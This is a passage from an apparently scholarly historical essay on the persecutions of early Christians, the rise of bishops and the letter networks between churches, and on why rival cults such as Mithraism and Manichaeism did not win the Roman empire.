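Valerian attacked the church as an organisation. In August 257 he exiled clergy who would not honour the Roman gods and banned Christian meetings and visits to cemeteries. A year later he ordered the immediate execution of bishops, priests and deacons who held to their faith. Christian senators were to lose their property and be executed if they persisted, and Christians in the imperial household became slaves on the emperor's estates. In August 258 officials killed Xystus, the bishop of Rome, with four of his deacons, and in September they beheaded Cyprian.

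Exile could backfire. When the authorities sent Dionysius to Cephro, a village where everyone was still pagan, he soon gathered a congregation there. In 260 the Persians captured Valerian. His son Gallienus cancelled the measures and returned the confiscated buildings, in effect recognizing that churches could own property.

More than forty years of peace followed. According to Eusebius, emperors appointed Christians as governors and excused them from the sacrifices, and congregations outgrew their buildings. The known victims were mainly soldiers, such as Marinus, whom a rival for promotion denounced as a Christian.

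Galerius pressed his colleague Diocletian to act against the Christians, and in February 303 Diocletian agreed, on condition that there be as little bloodshed as possible. The first edict ordered officials to demolish churches and burn Christian books, and it stripped upper-class Christians of their rank and legal protection. Later edicts ordered the clergy imprisoned, and in 304 the emperors again required everyone to sacrifice. Four emperors now shared power, and enforcement depended on which of them ruled a province. Constantius, who held Gaul and Britain, did little beyond pulling down some buildings.

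In the east the persecution came in waves. In 309 Maximinus, who ruled Egypt and Syria, had sacrificial wine sprinkled on all the food in the markets and posted men at the public baths to sprinkle the bathers. Pagans disliked this too. In Palestine, Christians sentenced to the copper mines at Phaino held regular services there until the governor found out during an inspection.

Galerius gave up the persecution in April 311, when he was dying. In his edict he admitted that many Christians had persisted, and complained that they were now worshipping neither the old gods nor their own. He allowed them to meet and rebuild their churches, and asked for their prayers. Maximinus resumed the harassment within months and did not stop until the end of 312.

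### How many died

In the classic estimate, Gibbon put the number of martyrs after 303 at somewhat under 2,000. He counted 92 in *Martyrs of Palestine* by Eusebius, who lived there. He took Palestine to be a sixteenth of the eastern empire, which gives 92 × 16 = 1,472 deaths in the east, and added an allowance for the west.

Gibbon's estimate is weak because it treats Palestine as typical. Eusebius, who also visited southern Egypt, claims that executions there reached a hundred in a single day. A recently published source, the *History of the Episcopate of Alexandria*, gives 643 executions for that city alone, a third of Gibbon's total. Kinzig reports serious modern estimates of 3,000 to 3,500 executions for the whole empire under Diocletian and his successors. On Stark's growth curve, the church was gaining that many people every week in the 290s. If there were 6 million Christians, even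 these higher estimates mean that only about one in 1,700 to 2,000 was executed.

Candida Moss argued in *The Myth of Persecution* (2013) that Christians later exaggerated their persecution into a story of continual martyrdom. Scholars generally agree with her about how often persecution happened, and *The Maltreatment of Early Christians* notes that they usually describe it as "local and sporadic".

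Kinzig objects to Moss's treatment of the sources. He argues that all ancient historians wrote to move and entertain their readers, so martyr stories should be read like any other ancient text. He checks whether the names, titles and dates in a story match other evidence, and whether its events are plausible without miracles. He adds that Cyprian, Eusebius and Lactantius, a teacher at Diocletian's court, saw some of what they describe. These checks can expose a bad forgery, but a careful forger could get a governor's title right. Kinzig and Moss are closer than the argument suggests, since he thinks many of the later legends have no historical basis, and she does not deny that Romans killed Christians.

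A low death toll is also a poor measure of how frightened people were. Many more Christians lost property or came out of prison maimed, and thousands had to decide in public whether to sacrifice.

### Late, brief and reversible

Hopkins thinks historians should stop asking why the Romans persecuted Christians and ask why they did it "so little and so late". He answers that the government did not notice Christians for a long time, and that its own legal scruples, such as Trajan's ban on anonymous accusations, protected them in the meantime. He estimates that there were at least a million Christians by 250. The delay explains much of why persecution failed, but it can't be the whole answer, since a million people were still less than 2 per cent of the empire's population.

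The short duration of the persecution probably mattered more. Decius's campaign was already fading when he died, but Valerian's order to kill the clergy had been in force for less than two years when the Persians captured him. Kinzig notes that at least three bishops were needed to consecrate a new one. If Valerian had reigned for another twenty years and governors had kept executing bishops, the church might have had real trouble replacing them.

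People could also return to the church easily, which mattered at least as much. A Christian who had sacrificed went home to the same family and Christian friends. According to the network theory, personal ties kept people in the church, and Decius left those ties intact. He demanded a single sacrifice and offered nothing to replace the congregation.

Christians' neighbours probably also became less hostile, most likely during the forty years of peace, though this is harder to tell. In 249, before Decius had ordered anything, a crowd in Alexandria stoned a woman named Quinta because she would not sacrifice. Nine years later, pagans in Carthage showed sympathy for Cyprian when soldiers took him to his trial. Athanasius says pagans in Alexandria hid Christians from the authorities after 303, but he wrote this some fifty years later to shame the Arians, so he had a reason to make the pagans look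 kind. Several eastern cities petitioned Maximinus to expel their Christians, but Kinzig thinks the government organised those petitions. Both Trajan's rule and the later edicts needed local people to cooperate, so a fall in hostility would have made them less effective.

There is little evidence that martyrs converted the people who watched them die. When a leopard mauled Saturus, one of Perpetua's companions, and left him covered in blood, the crowd at Carthage shouted "Well bathed!", a greeting from the public baths. The same spectators were appalled to see two young women stripped and thrown to a wild cow, but that doesn't mean they became Christians. The people whose reactions the sources record in most detail were Christians already, such as four soldiers in Alexandria who made signs of encouragement to a defendant.

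### Was persecution good for Christianity?

Hopkins concludes that "in terms of number, persecution was good for Christianity". Fear of persecution held congregations together and kept out the insincere. The number of Christians grew fastest in absolute terms in the century of the great persecutions.

A constant-growth curve can't show that persecution helped Christianity grow, because it would rise just as steeply if no Christian had ever been persecuted. The timing also counts against this claim. On Stark's curve there were about 1.6 million Christians in 260 and 6.3 million in 300, so roughly three-quarters of the third century's growth came during the long peace after 260. Eusebius remembered those years as the time when the churches filled up. Persecution may well have made the remaining members more committed, as Hopkins says, but that doesn't mean it made them more numerous.

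### Where repression worked

In other places repression did break or contain a religion. Christian emperors confiscated Donatist churches in 316 or 317 and tried force again in 347, without much success. From 405 Honorius outlawed the Donatists as heretics and ordered them to unite with the Catholics, and he repeated the order after a conference at Carthage in 411. Kinzig writes that Donatism then survived only in scattered congregations. Honorius had an advantage over Decius because Catholic bishops in almost every African town wanted the Donatists as members and offered them much the same worship.

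In Persia, Shapur II's officials executed bishops, priests and ascetics for more than thirty years from the 340s. Later kings tolerated the church for long stretches, but converting from Zoroastrianism, the state religion, to Christianity was still punishable by death in the later fifth century. Christians remained a minority there.

Japan suppressed Christianity more persistently than Rome did. Perhaps 300,000 Japanese were Christians when the shogun's government banned the religion in 1614. The government killed or expelled the missionaries, executed several thousand believers and paid informers. It also made every household register with a Buddhist temple, whose priest had to certify every year that the family was not Christian. When missionaries returned in the 1860s, they found tens of thousands of people still practising in secret, most of them in villages around Nagasaki. The Japanese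 authorities had kept checking for more than two centuries, whereas the surviving certificates of sacrifice from Roman Egypt all date from the summer of 250.

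## How did bishops hold scattered congregations together?

Around the year 100, Christians had no headquarters, no common treasury and no agreed list of sacred books. Hopkins guesses there were about 7,000 Christians in a hundred or so communities. By 250, one bishop usually ran the church in each city, and the bishops of Rome and Carthage were sending each other copies of their correspondence.

### From several leaders to one

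The earliest good evidence is a letter from the church at Rome to the church at Corinth, where some members had thrown out their leaders. Tradition names its author as Clement. In *The Epistle of Clement to the Corinthians, 44*, he writes that the apostles foresaw "strife for the title of bishop" and arranged for approved men to succeed one another. He calls the ousted men presbyters (elders) and says they held the office of bishop. Corinth therefore seems to have had several bishops at once, and Clement mentions no single head of the church there or at Rome. Evidence Unseen's *Clement of Rome (1 Clement)* reports that proposed dates for the letter range from 65 to 110 and that most scholars favour the reign of Domitian (81–96).

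Ignatius, bishop of Antioch, describes a different arrangement in the letters he wrote on his way to execution in Rome. Each church he writes to in Asia Minor has one bishop, with presbyters and deacons under him. "Let no man do anything connected with the Church without the bishop," he tells the Christians of Smyrna, in the *Ante-Nicene Fathers* translation. If he wrote around 110, the traditional date, some cities had a single bishop within a few decades of Clement's letter.

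That date is disputed. Foster (2021), in *The Ignatian Problem*, defends the majority view that seven of the letters are genuine. Reinhard Hübner and Thomas Lechner think someone forged them later. Lechner dates them to 165–175 because he reads a passage about a star as a parody of myths taught by the followers of Valentinus, a second-century Christian teacher. Foster answers that the resemblance is weak, and that even a real parody would only prove that one passage was late. The dispute has also been partisan. William Killen, a Presbyterian whose church had no bishops of this kind, argued in *The Ignatian Epistles Entirely Spurious* (1886) that Ignatius wrote none of the letters. Scholars have recently begun to treat the date and the authorship as separate questions, according to *The Date and Authenticity of the Ignatian Letters* (2020).

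Even if the letters are early, they are better evidence of what Ignatius wanted than of what every church did. He would hardly have repeated the order so often if everyone already obeyed it, and his letter to Rome doesn't mention a bishop there.

In about 180 Irenaeus, bishop of Lyon, listed twelve bishops of Rome in an unbroken line from the apostles. He used the list against teachers who claimed to have secret traditions from Jesus. If the apostles had known any secrets, he argued, they would have passed them on to the men they put in charge of the churches. But Irenaeus was wrongly assuming that Rome had always had a single bishop, as it did in his own day. The letter attributed to Clement, who is third on the list, suggests that a group led the church. In a letter of about 190 Irenaeus himself called the earlier leaders at Rome presbyters.

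According to Merkle's 2016 review of *The Original Bishops*, Alistair Stewart argues that each house congregation began with a single leader rather than a group. This leader was probably the wealthy householder who provided the meal. When the leaders met as a city-wide body, people called them presbyters. In Stewart's account, one man did not take charge of all the congregations in a city until around 200. Merkle objects that the New Testament letter of James mentions "elders of the church" but no other officer, and that other passages expect a bishop to teach. On either account, a typical city in the year 100 had several Christian leaders and no one in charge of them all.

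### Few writers and fewer surviving letters

Hopkins suggests that the single bishop came late partly because there weren't enough educated men. He assumes that 30 per cent of Christians were adult men, and that 20 per cent of those men could read to some degree and 2 per cent could read and write fluently. The table applies his rates to the totals on his growth curve.

| Year | Christians | Adult men | Some literacy | Fluent |
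|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,000 | 2,100 | 420 | 42 |
| 178 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 600 |
| 200 | 210,000 | 63,000 | 12,600 | 1,260 |

Hopkins estimates that roughly 42 Christian men were fluently literate in AD 100. He calls the figure "a symbol for a small number of unknown size", but two or three times as many would still be very few. If there were a hundred communities and 42 such men, at least fifty-eight communities had none. A community of seventy would have had four men with some literacy (Hopkins writes two, but 20 per cent of his twenty men is four). He concludes that every community could have found an educated leader only near the end of the second century.

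Those few men wrote far more letters than survive. Hopkins estimated 10,000 letters for the years 50 to 150, assuming that each of fifty communities wrote or received two a year. About one in 200 survives. If all the letters passed between these communities, each would be counted twice, so the total would fall to 5,000 and about one in a hundred would survive. Two a year is a modest assumption, since it requires only about two or three letters annually from each of the forty-two fluent men.

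A historian tracing the rise of the bishop is working from perhaps 1 per cent or less of the letters written. Letters telling people to obey the bishop had a good chance of being copied, but no letters survive from the Corinthians who removed their leaders. Ignatius's letters were so useful that somebody in the later fourth century expanded all seven and added six more in his name. According to Foster, this longer collection was the dominant version until the seventeenth century.

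### How the churches kept in touch

Churches kept in contact through letters and envoys. Paul ends his letter to the Christians in Rome by recommending Phoebe, a deacon from a port near Corinth, and asking them to take her in. Later bishops issued letters certifying that a traveller belonged to the church, which allowed him to join the sacred meal in a strange city. Ignatius reports that the churches nearest to Antioch had sent bishops, presbyters and deacons there as envoys, and he thanks another church for receiving two of his own companions. Leaders could also withhold hospitality from their opponents. In the New Testament's third letter of John, a local leader named Diotrephes refuses to receive the writer's messengers and expels anyone who does.

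Beliefs were easier to share by letter than customs. Hopkins calls statements of belief "an economy travel package" because someone could test a stranger with a few questions, while experienced members had to teach the detailed rules of daily life. On his growth curve, about 40 per cent of adult Christians had joined within the previous ten years, so there were always many beginners.

Shared scriptures came more slowly. Hopkins doubts that most communities owned a full set of even the core Christian texts before about 150. Around 200, Serapion, bishop of Antioch, let the Christians of Rhossus, a nearby town, read a gospel attributed to Peter, and banned it only after borrowing a copy and reading it himself. Some Latin copies of Paul's letters include short introductions written by followers of Marcion, which the copyists evidently didn't recognise as heretical.

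Within his own city, a bishop's power came largely from controlling the collection, paying the clergy and choosing new ones. In 250 Cyprian stopped the monthly payments of clergy who had deserted their posts. When he sent agents to distribute relief and look for suitable recruits, a deacon named Felicissimus threatened to refuse communion to anyone who cooperated. Felicissimus's supporters soon had their own bishop, and Novatian sent another candidate, so by 252 three men claimed to be bishop of Carthage.

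A bishop's most severe penalty was to exclude someone from communion, the sacred meal. It worked only if other bishops honoured it, because otherwise the person could take communion in the next town.

### Cyprian's letters and the 87 bishops

Cyprian's correspondence shows how bishops kept in contact by letter. About eighty letters survive from a period of about ten years, some of them addressed to him. That is more surviving letters than Hopkins counts for all Christian communities from 50 to 150. While in hiding in 250, Cyprian appointed a reader and a subdeacon because too few clergy were available to carry his letters to Rome. He sent one letter back to Rome because the handwriting, the wording and even the paper made him suspect a forgery. When Cornelius and Novatian both claimed to be bishop of Rome, the Africans sent two bishops to find out what had happened. Cyprian later sent Cornelius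 a list of the legitimate African bishops so that he would know whose letters to accept.

When bishops of equal standing disagreed, no one had the authority to overrule either side. Two Spanish bishops, Basilides and Martial, had lost their posts after obtaining certificates of sacrifice under Decius. Basilides went to Rome and persuaded Bishop Stephen to support him. The Spanish congregations wrote to Carthage, where Cyprian and his colleagues backed the bishops who had replaced them.

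Stephen and Cyprian then quarrelled over whether people baptised by a breakaway group such as Novatian's had to be baptised again to join the main church. Stephen said no and appealed to custom. Cyprian said they had to be baptised, and that this would be their first baptism because heretics could not baptise anyone. The Africans had their own precedent, a synod at Carthage that *A History of the Councils of the Church* dates to between 218 and 222.

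On 1 September 256 Cyprian assembled bishops from three African provinces to decide whether baptisms by heretics were valid. CCEL's *The Seventh Council of Carthage under Cyprian* reproduces the minutes. Presbyters, deacons and much of the congregation attended, and Cyprian's letters on the question were read aloud. He told the bishops that nobody present "set himself up as a bishop of bishops", and that nobody would lose communion for disagreeing. Each bishop then gave his opinion. Libosus of Vaga remarked that Jesus had said "I am the truth", not "I am the custom." All 87 votes supported Cyprian, including two that Natalis of Oea cast for absent colleagues.

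The unanimous vote is limited evidence that Africa's bishops agreed. Everyone knew Cyprian's view before the voting began, and two recently appointed bishops admitted that they had waited to hear their elders. One speaker complained that "some of us" supported heretics, yet none of those bishops spoke. If Harnack was right that Africa had about 150 bishops, more than sixty cast no vote, and opponents could have stayed at home.

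Stephen did not change his position after the vote. Firmilian, bishop of Caesarea in Cappadocia, wrote to Cyprian that Stephen had refused to see the African envoys and had told his people not to give them shelter. Firmilian thought Stephen had cut off only himself by trying to cut off everyone else. Stephen died in 257 and Cyprian in 258, and Rome and Africa went on baptising in their own ways.

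### Unity before it existed

Hopkins calls the claim that scattered Christian groups formed a single Church in the first two centuries "a blatant yet forceful denial of reality." He writes that the rabbis seem eventually to have accepted that they were bound to disagree, while Christian leaders kept insisting on one correct belief. This insistence gave distant groups a reason to write to each other, but it also turned ordinary differences into grounds for expulsion. Hopkins acknowledges that quarrels leave more trace in the sources than tolerance does.

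Around 190, Victor, bishop of Rome, tried to exclude the churches of Asia because they celebrated Easter on the date of the Jewish Passover. Synods met in several provinces, and most agreed with Victor about the date. But Irenaeus and others told him not to break with whole churches over it, and pointed out that earlier bishops had disagreed and still shared communion. His attempt seems to have failed.

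The groups that lost these disputes used the same methods. Marcion's churches and Novatian's had bishops, and Novatian sent out letters and envoys as Cornelius did. Carthage had three rival bishops in 252, and an outsider would have had trouble telling which one led the real church.

### Emperors as referees

Bishops showed which colleagues they recognized by exchanging letters. In about 268, a synod at Antioch deposed the city's bishop, Paul of Samosata, for false teaching about Christ and for behaving like a high official, with a throne and attendants. It chose Domnus in his place and told the bishops of Rome and Alexandria, so that they would write to Domnus and accept letters from him. Paul refused to leave the church building, and his opponents appealed to the pagan emperor Aurelian, who had just recovered Antioch from the rulers of Palmyra. According to Eusebius, the only source, Aurelian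 awarded the building in about 272 to whichever side the bishops of Italy and Rome corresponded with.

Aurelian was settling a property dispute and did not need to judge the theology. But his test made the exchange of letters legally decisive, and officials could now evict Paul, which the synod had been unable to do.

Constantine called the meetings himself. When a party in Africa rejected Caecilian as bishop of Carthage, its members asked him for judges from Gaul. A hearing of bishops at Rome in 313 found for Caecilian. His opponents complained again, and Constantine summoned a larger council to Arles in 314, with bishops from as far away as Britain. He told the bishop of Syracuse to travel in a government carriage. The council upheld Caecilian. It also reversed the decision of Cyprian's 87 bishops, ruling that converts from other groups who had been baptised in the name of the Father, Son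 and Holy Spirit needed only the laying on of hands. Christians who became provincial governors were to carry letters from their own bishop, and the council put them under the supervision of the bishop where they served.

The losing side refused to accept this and became the Donatists, who continued to rebaptise and cited Cyprian as their authority.

In 325 Constantine brought more than 250 bishops, nearly all from the east, to Nicaea in Asia Minor. The main issue was the teaching of Arius, a presbyter of Alexandria, that God the Son had a beginning and was not God in the same sense as the Father. The bishops adopted a creed that excluded this view, and Constantine exiled Arius and the two bishops who would not sign. The bishops also turned existing practices into rules. All the bishops of a province should take part in choosing a new one, with at least three present. A bishop could not admit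 people whom another bishop had excluded, and each province was to hold a synod twice a year to review these exclusions.

### A state within the state?

Gibbon thought that the church had become "an independent and increasing state in the heart of the Roman empire". This fits the church in a single city fairly well, since a third-century bishop had revenue, staff, buildings and a court. Paul had told the Corinthians not to sue each other before pagan judges, and a church manual from third-century Syria advises bishops to hear disputes on Mondays, so that the parties had the rest of the week to make peace before Sunday's service. The church at Rome, with its clergy and 1,500 dependants in 251, must have needed regular administration. Still, a bishop's only sanction against people who ignored his verdict was to exclude them from the church. Constantine gave the verdicts legal force, in a law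 usually dated to 318. A second law, of 333, let either party take a case to the bishop even if the other objected, and allowed no appeal, though some historians have doubted that this law is genuine. From 398 emperors required both parties to agree to the bishop hearing the case.

Gibbon's description fits relations between cities much less well. Before Constantine, the churches formed a rather loose federation, with no common treasury and no court above the provincial synods, and no bishop could make another obey. This looseness also helped the church survive persecution, because if the authorities killed the bishop of Rome, the bishop of Carthage could still write to other churches.

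Emperors gave bishops transport, called general councils and used the threat of exile, but couldn't make the bishops agree. Constantine recalled Arius from exile within a few years of the Council of Nicaea. Athanasius, the council's best-known defender, was exiled five times under four emperors, and each time many Christians in Egypt still treated him as their bishop.

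## Why did Mithraism, Manichaeism and other cults not win the empire?

If close-knit groups, bishops or a ban on other gods explain Christianity's success, rival religions with the same features should also have done well. The table compares five rivals with Christianity before Constantine.

| Religion | How people joined | Who could join | Organisation | Other gods | Relation to the Roman state |
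|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mithras | Initiation into a private group | Men, plus a few women in the fourth century | Small separate groups, each under a "Father" | Allowed | Loyal and mostly ignored |
| Manichaeism | Missionaries and family ties | Men and women, in two classes | One head, with teachers, bishops and presbyters | Forbidden | Pagan and Christian emperors persecuted it |
| Isis | Public festivals and temples; initiation for a few | Men and women | Priests of each temple | Allowed | Sometimes suppressed at Rome, later favoured |
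| Jupiter Dolichenus | Contacts in the army | Mainly soldiers and officials | Priests of each temple | Allowed | Loyal |
| Judaism | Birth, and some conversion | Anyone who accepted the law, including circumcision for men | Local synagogues | Forbidden | Tolerated as ancestral |
| Christianity | Personal ties and some missionaries | Anyone who accepted baptism | Bishops in contact with one another | Forbidden | Persecuted at intervals |

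### The cult of Mithras

Worshippers of Mithras pictured him in Persian dress, killing a bull. Hutton (2026), in *Mithras*, argues that the cult began in Italy in the 90s, probably at Rome, and was falsely presented as ancient Persian wisdom, since nobody has found a trace of it in Persia. Within about fifty years it had reached both Britain and Mesopotamia. The earliest mention of Christians in Britain dates from around 200, so Mithraism spread that far much faster than Christianity did.

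A man joined a Mithraic group by initiation. According to *The transformation of Mithraea in the Late Roman period* (Walsh, 2023), he was stripped and blindfolded, his hands were tied, and members brought him before their leader, the Father, where he "died" and was reborn as one of them. He could then rise through seven grades, from Raven to Father, though Hutton is not sure that every group used them. Members feasted together, often on chicken and young pig.

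There is no sign that anyone had authority over the Fathers. Walsh sees no evidence that the cult ever had a doctrine, and *Was there a network of Roman Mithraists?* (2018) cites research suggesting that its groups stayed mainly local. Yet the image of the bull-killing is recognisable across the empire. *The Network(s) of Mithraism* (Chalupa, Výtvarová and colleagues, 2021) points out that Christians built a system to police belief and still often failed to get agreement. A picture and a room were probably easier to copy than a creed. But without shared leaders, the cult had nobody to send missionaries or to help a group in trouble.

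Mithras only partly deserves his reputation as a soldiers' god. Chalupa and colleagues cite a study of inscriptions in which soldiers were no more than a fifth of the identifiable worshippers in any province except Britain. Merchants, civil servants and slaves of respectable households joined too. Customs officials in the Danube provinces left 126 known monuments. Of these, 36 honour Mithras and 19 honour Jupiter, although many of the Mithras monuments come from a single town, Poetovio.

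Chalupa and colleagues also tested the army's role by dividing the empire into 613 regions, of which 209 have some trace of Mithras and 66 had a legionary fortress. They found no significant correlation between the two, but they left out the 382 regions that had neither, which makes a link harder to detect. By their counts, traces of Mithras appear in 44 of the 66 fortress regions (67 per cent) and in 165 of the other 547 (30 per cent). In a second test, they found that Mithraic sites tended to lie on routes between neighbouring fortresses, though the correlations were all below 0.2. Most likely, the cult spread along army roads and through army postings to places where mostly civilians took it up.

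### The shrines at Ostia

The best evidence for the size of Mithraism comes from Ostia, the harbour town of Rome, where archaeologists have found about twenty shrines. Corvinus' *Mithras in Ostia* (2023) allows twenty to thirty men for each, Hutton puts the limit for a typical shrine at twenty seated or forty standing, and the latest one at Ostia held about twelve. At thirty men each, twenty shrines would have held 600, or 1.5 per cent of a town of 40,000. Estimates of Ostia's population run from roughly 25,000 to 60,000. The true share could be lower, because the shrines were not all in use at once, or higher, because part of the town is unexcavated and members may not all have come on the same day.

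The same calculation for the whole empire starts from Hutton's count of 420 ruined shrines of Mithras. If archaeologists have found only one in ten, and each served forty men, there were about 168,000 worshippers, or 0.3 per cent of 60 million people. On Stark's growth curve, Christians passed that number in the 190s.

In Rome itself, Christians may have only modestly outnumbered worshippers of Mithras as late as the reign of Decius. One modern guess is that the city had at least 680 Mithraic shrines, which at thirty men each would mean about 20,000 worshippers. Harnack estimated that it had 30,000 Christians in 251.

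Small rooms alone did not limit Mithraism, because when a group outgrew its shrine, some members moved to another, much as Christians could start a new house church. Sonnemans, in *The Mithras-Scape*, thinks the closed, private meetings helped make the cult popular. Excluding women was a greater handicap. A man who joined could not bring his wife, mother or daughters, so whole households could not convert together, and a mother had no part in raising her children as members.

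New members of the cult of Mithras also did not give up their other gods. Hutton describes the cult as the worship of one god within a wider pagan system. In a fourth-century house at Rome, the way down to the Mithraic shrine was behind a domestic shrine with statues of Isis-Fortuna, Serapis, Hercules, Apollo and several other gods.

### Could the world have become Mithraic?

According to Mithraeum's *Re-interpreting the Mysteries of Mithras* (2024), the French historian Ernest Renan thought the Roman world would be Mithraic today if it had not become Christian. The Belgian scholar Franz Cumont went further in *Mysteries of Mithra*, imagining a "ferocious and implacable duel" between the two religions for "the dominion of the world", though he admitted that no account of the fight survives.

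Neither the numbers at Ostia nor the lack of women members gives either man much support. A cult closed to half the population could have become universal only by changing its rules, and the groups that did admit women did so only in the fourth century and in few places. Renan's own explanation of the church's strength also counts against him. In *The History of the Origins of Christianity. Book VII. Marcus-Aurelius*, he describes the third-century bishop as a magistrate who handled wills, guardianships and lawsuits, and the church as "a vast agency of popular interests". Nothing suggests that a Father of Mithras did any such work outside his own small circle.

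A stronger argument for Renan's view is that the cult had the support of emperors. In 308 Diocletian and his fellow rulers restored a shrine of Mithras at Carnuntum on the Danube and called the god the protector of their rule. But an emperor could have made Mithras the chief god of the empire without closing any temples of Jupiter. Without Christianity, the empire would most likely have gone on worshipping many gods, including Mithras.

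Mithraism began to shrink before any emperor was Christian. Hutton says it grew until the 250s, then shrank, revived in the fourth century and collapsed from the 380s. Chalupa and colleagues link the earlier decline to the social and political upheavals of the third century. Walsh dates the last wall paintings in a shrine at Hawarte in Syria to the early fifth century, so Hutton is slightly early in saying the cult had vanished by 400. Christians wrecked some of the shrines, and Hutton considers Christianity's triumph the main reason the cult ended.

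### Manichaeism

Manichaeism was much more like Christianity. Its founder, Mani, grew up in third-century Mesopotamia, under Persian rule, and taught that light and darkness were at war. He called himself an apostle of Jesus Christ, wrote his own scriptures and sent out missionaries. Imperium Romanum, a popular history site, dates their arrivals in Egypt to 244 and 251, and in Rome to before 280.

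The Manichaean church had two classes of member. The elect gave up sex, meat, wine and property. The hearers could marry and work, and they fed the elect. A hearer could expect only a better rebirth, in which he might become one of the elect. Augustine, who later became bishop of Hippo, was a hearer for about nine years.

In an order sent from Alexandria on 31 March, probably in 297 or 302, Diocletian told the governor of Africa to burn the Manichaean leaders together with their books (translated in Harland 2023, *Persians*). Followers who persisted were to die and forfeit their property, while officials and people of rank were to go to the mines at Phaeno in Palestine or to the island of Prokonnesos. Diocletian's main objections were that the teaching was new, when it was "highly criminal" to reopen questions that the ancestors had settled, and that it came from Persia, Rome's enemy, and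 might infect the Romans like snake venom.

Christians could not easily be accused of working for Persia, but Diocletian ordered their books burned too in 303. Nobody knows how many Manichaeans died under his order against their religion.

Manichaeans certainly survived it in Egypt. *The Manichaeans of Kellis* describes fourth-century religious texts and family letters that excavators found in the same houses at Kellis, a village in an oasis in the western desert. In one letter a mother learns that her son is travelling with a leader called the Teacher and learning Latin, perhaps for missionary work in the west. Brand (2022), in *Religion and the Everyday Life of Manichaeans in Kellis*, warns against picturing a tightly organised, all-embracing community. As with the Christians of Roman Africa, people could be Manichaeans in some parts of their lives and neighbours or traders in others.

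According to the encyclopedia article *Manichaeism*, the Manichaean group at Kellis saw itself as a kind of Christian sect. This was dangerous under Christian emperors because it made the group's members heretics. In 372 Valentinian I ordered the confiscation of houses where Manichaeans taught, and in 381 Theodosius took away their right to leave or inherit property. Justinian made the religion a capital crime in the sixth century. Brown (1969) treats its decline as a symptom of a more exclusive and localised society, and so attributes it to the empire rather than to any defect in the religion.

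Manichaeism also started late, which makes it hard to believe that it rivalled Christianity in size, as Leveritt (2015) suggests. If it had 1,000 Roman followers in 244, a generous estimate, and grew by 40 per cent a decade, as fast as Christianity on Stark's curve, it would have had about 6,600 followers in 300 and 97,000 in 380. Stark's curve gives that second number for Christians around 176. By 380 the emperors were enforcing Christianity, so Manichaeism could have been just as attractive and still have lost.

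Outside the empire, Manichaeism won over Bögü, the khagan (supreme ruler) of the Uighurs, a Turkic people of the Mongolian steppe. He adopted it about 763 and made it his state's religion. It lost ground after he was overthrown and killed in 780, and later recovered, but the Uighur state fell in 840. Uighur refugees founded a kingdom further west, where Manichaeism remained official for another century or so until Buddhism replaced it. Rulers' support thus sustained Manichaeism among one people for about two hundred years, with interruptions, but not permanently.

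### Isis and Jupiter Dolichenus

The cult of Isis was more open than the cult of Mithras in most ways. Women and men took part, the temples were large and partly open to the public, and a yearly festival, the *Navigium Isidis*, drew crowds. Kings also supported it early on. A 2020 study listed by Masaryk University's project on the spread of ancient religions, *Náboženství na sítích antického Středomoří*, found that the political activity of the Ptolemies, the Greek rulers of Egypt, had a significant effect on the cult's spread along the coast of Asia Minor. The last temple of Isis, at Philae on Egypt's southern border, stayed open until the 530s. But many people at the festival were spectators, and even devoted followers could still worship every other god.

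Jupiter Dolichenus was a god from the town of Doliche in northern Syria. Collar (2008), in *Networks and Religious Innovation in the Roman Empire*, traced the cult through its inscriptions and concluded that it had spread through strong ties, or close personal relationships, among Roman military officials. Such ties can carry a cult quickly from one posting to the next, but close colleagues tend to know the same people, so the cult may never get far outside their circle. That would fit its decline in the third century, when war disrupted the frontier army. Christians also had strong ties, but theirs ran through families, workshops and trade.

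### Did Jews seek converts?

Long before Christianity, Judaism demanded exclusive worship and had scripture, charity and communities across the empire. Historians dispute whether it also had missionaries. Louis Feldman argued in 1993 that Jews had won converts on a large scale. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus says that the Pharisees "traverse sea and land to make a single proselyte", and Cassius Dio writes that Tiberius expelled Jews from Rome because they were converting many people. Feldman also thought that the Jewish population had grown too fast for births alone to explain. Martin Goodman argued in 1994 that Jews accepted converts but felt no general duty to seek them, and that the verse in Matthew could refer to Pharisees recruiting other Jews to their own party.

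The population argument is the weakest part of Feldman's case, since nobody knows how many Jews there were at the start or end of the period. A story in Josephus fits Goodman's case better. Izates, a prince of Adiabene, a kingdom east of the Tigris, was staying at the court of Charax Spasinou, near the Persian Gulf. A Jewish merchant named Ananias was teaching the king's wives there, and through them he reached Izates. After Izates became king himself, he wanted to be circumcised, but Ananias advised against it because Izates's subjects might not accept a Jewish king. A stricter Jew from Galilee later persuaded him to go ahead. Jews could evidently pass on their religion through personal contacts, as Christians did, but Ananias discouraged full conversion.

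Roman law also made it harder to convert to Judaism. In the second century Antoninus Pius let Jews circumcise their own sons but nobody else, so a man who converted fully put himself and whoever circumcised him in legal danger.

Collar found that Jews outside Palestine began to display their identity more openly on their epitaphs in the second century, after the destruction of the Temple and the defeat of the revolt of 132. She thinks this crisis activated a network that already joined them, and that the network strengthened the commitment of existing Jews rather than recruiting outsiders. She also examined dedications to Theos Hypsistos, the "Highest God", which increased greatly in the second and third centuries, and argues that Gentile god-fearers added to the cult's numbers. If she is right, many pagans were attracted to one supreme God without becoming Jews or Christians.

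### What the comparison can prove

Christianity shared every feature in its row of the table with at least one other religion. Manichaeans also had missionaries, scriptures, bishops and a ban on other gods. Jews cared for their poor, and worshippers of Mithras met in small groups for sacred meals. None of these features can have been enough on its own to win the empire, although any of them may have been necessary.

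Christianity differed from its rivals in combining three features. It forbade the worship of other gods, actively welcomed outsiders of both sexes, and offered full membership to a married man with a job, without requiring circumcision. Judaism lacked at least the third feature, and Mithraism lacked the first two. Manichaeism came closest, falling short only by reserving its highest status for people who gave up ordinary life, but it arrived two centuries later.

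This is a reasonable hypothesis, but six cases are too few to establish it. Five yes-or-no traits can combine in thirty-two ways, so most combinations have no example. With only one winner, a historian who lists enough traits will always find a combination that no loser had. Christianity was also the only one of the six that a Roman emperor imposed on everyone else, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of its traits from the effect of that support.

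Calling most of these cults failures is also a little odd, because worshippers of Mithras or Isis never tried to replace the other gods. Judaism did not win the empire either, but it has outlived it by many centuries.

Collar, in *Religious Networks in the Roman Empire*, warns that people tend to explain an innovation's success in hindsight by its superiority, when it also depended on the social connections around it. Studying only the successful religion makes this mistake more likely. Suppose forty small groups in the first century had demanded that members give up all other gods, and thirty-nine had died out within a generation because the demand put people off. A historian who studied only the fortieth, Christianity, would conclude that exclusivity made religions grow. The other groups would have died out too quickly to leave shrines, and their opponents probably wouldn't have written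 about them.

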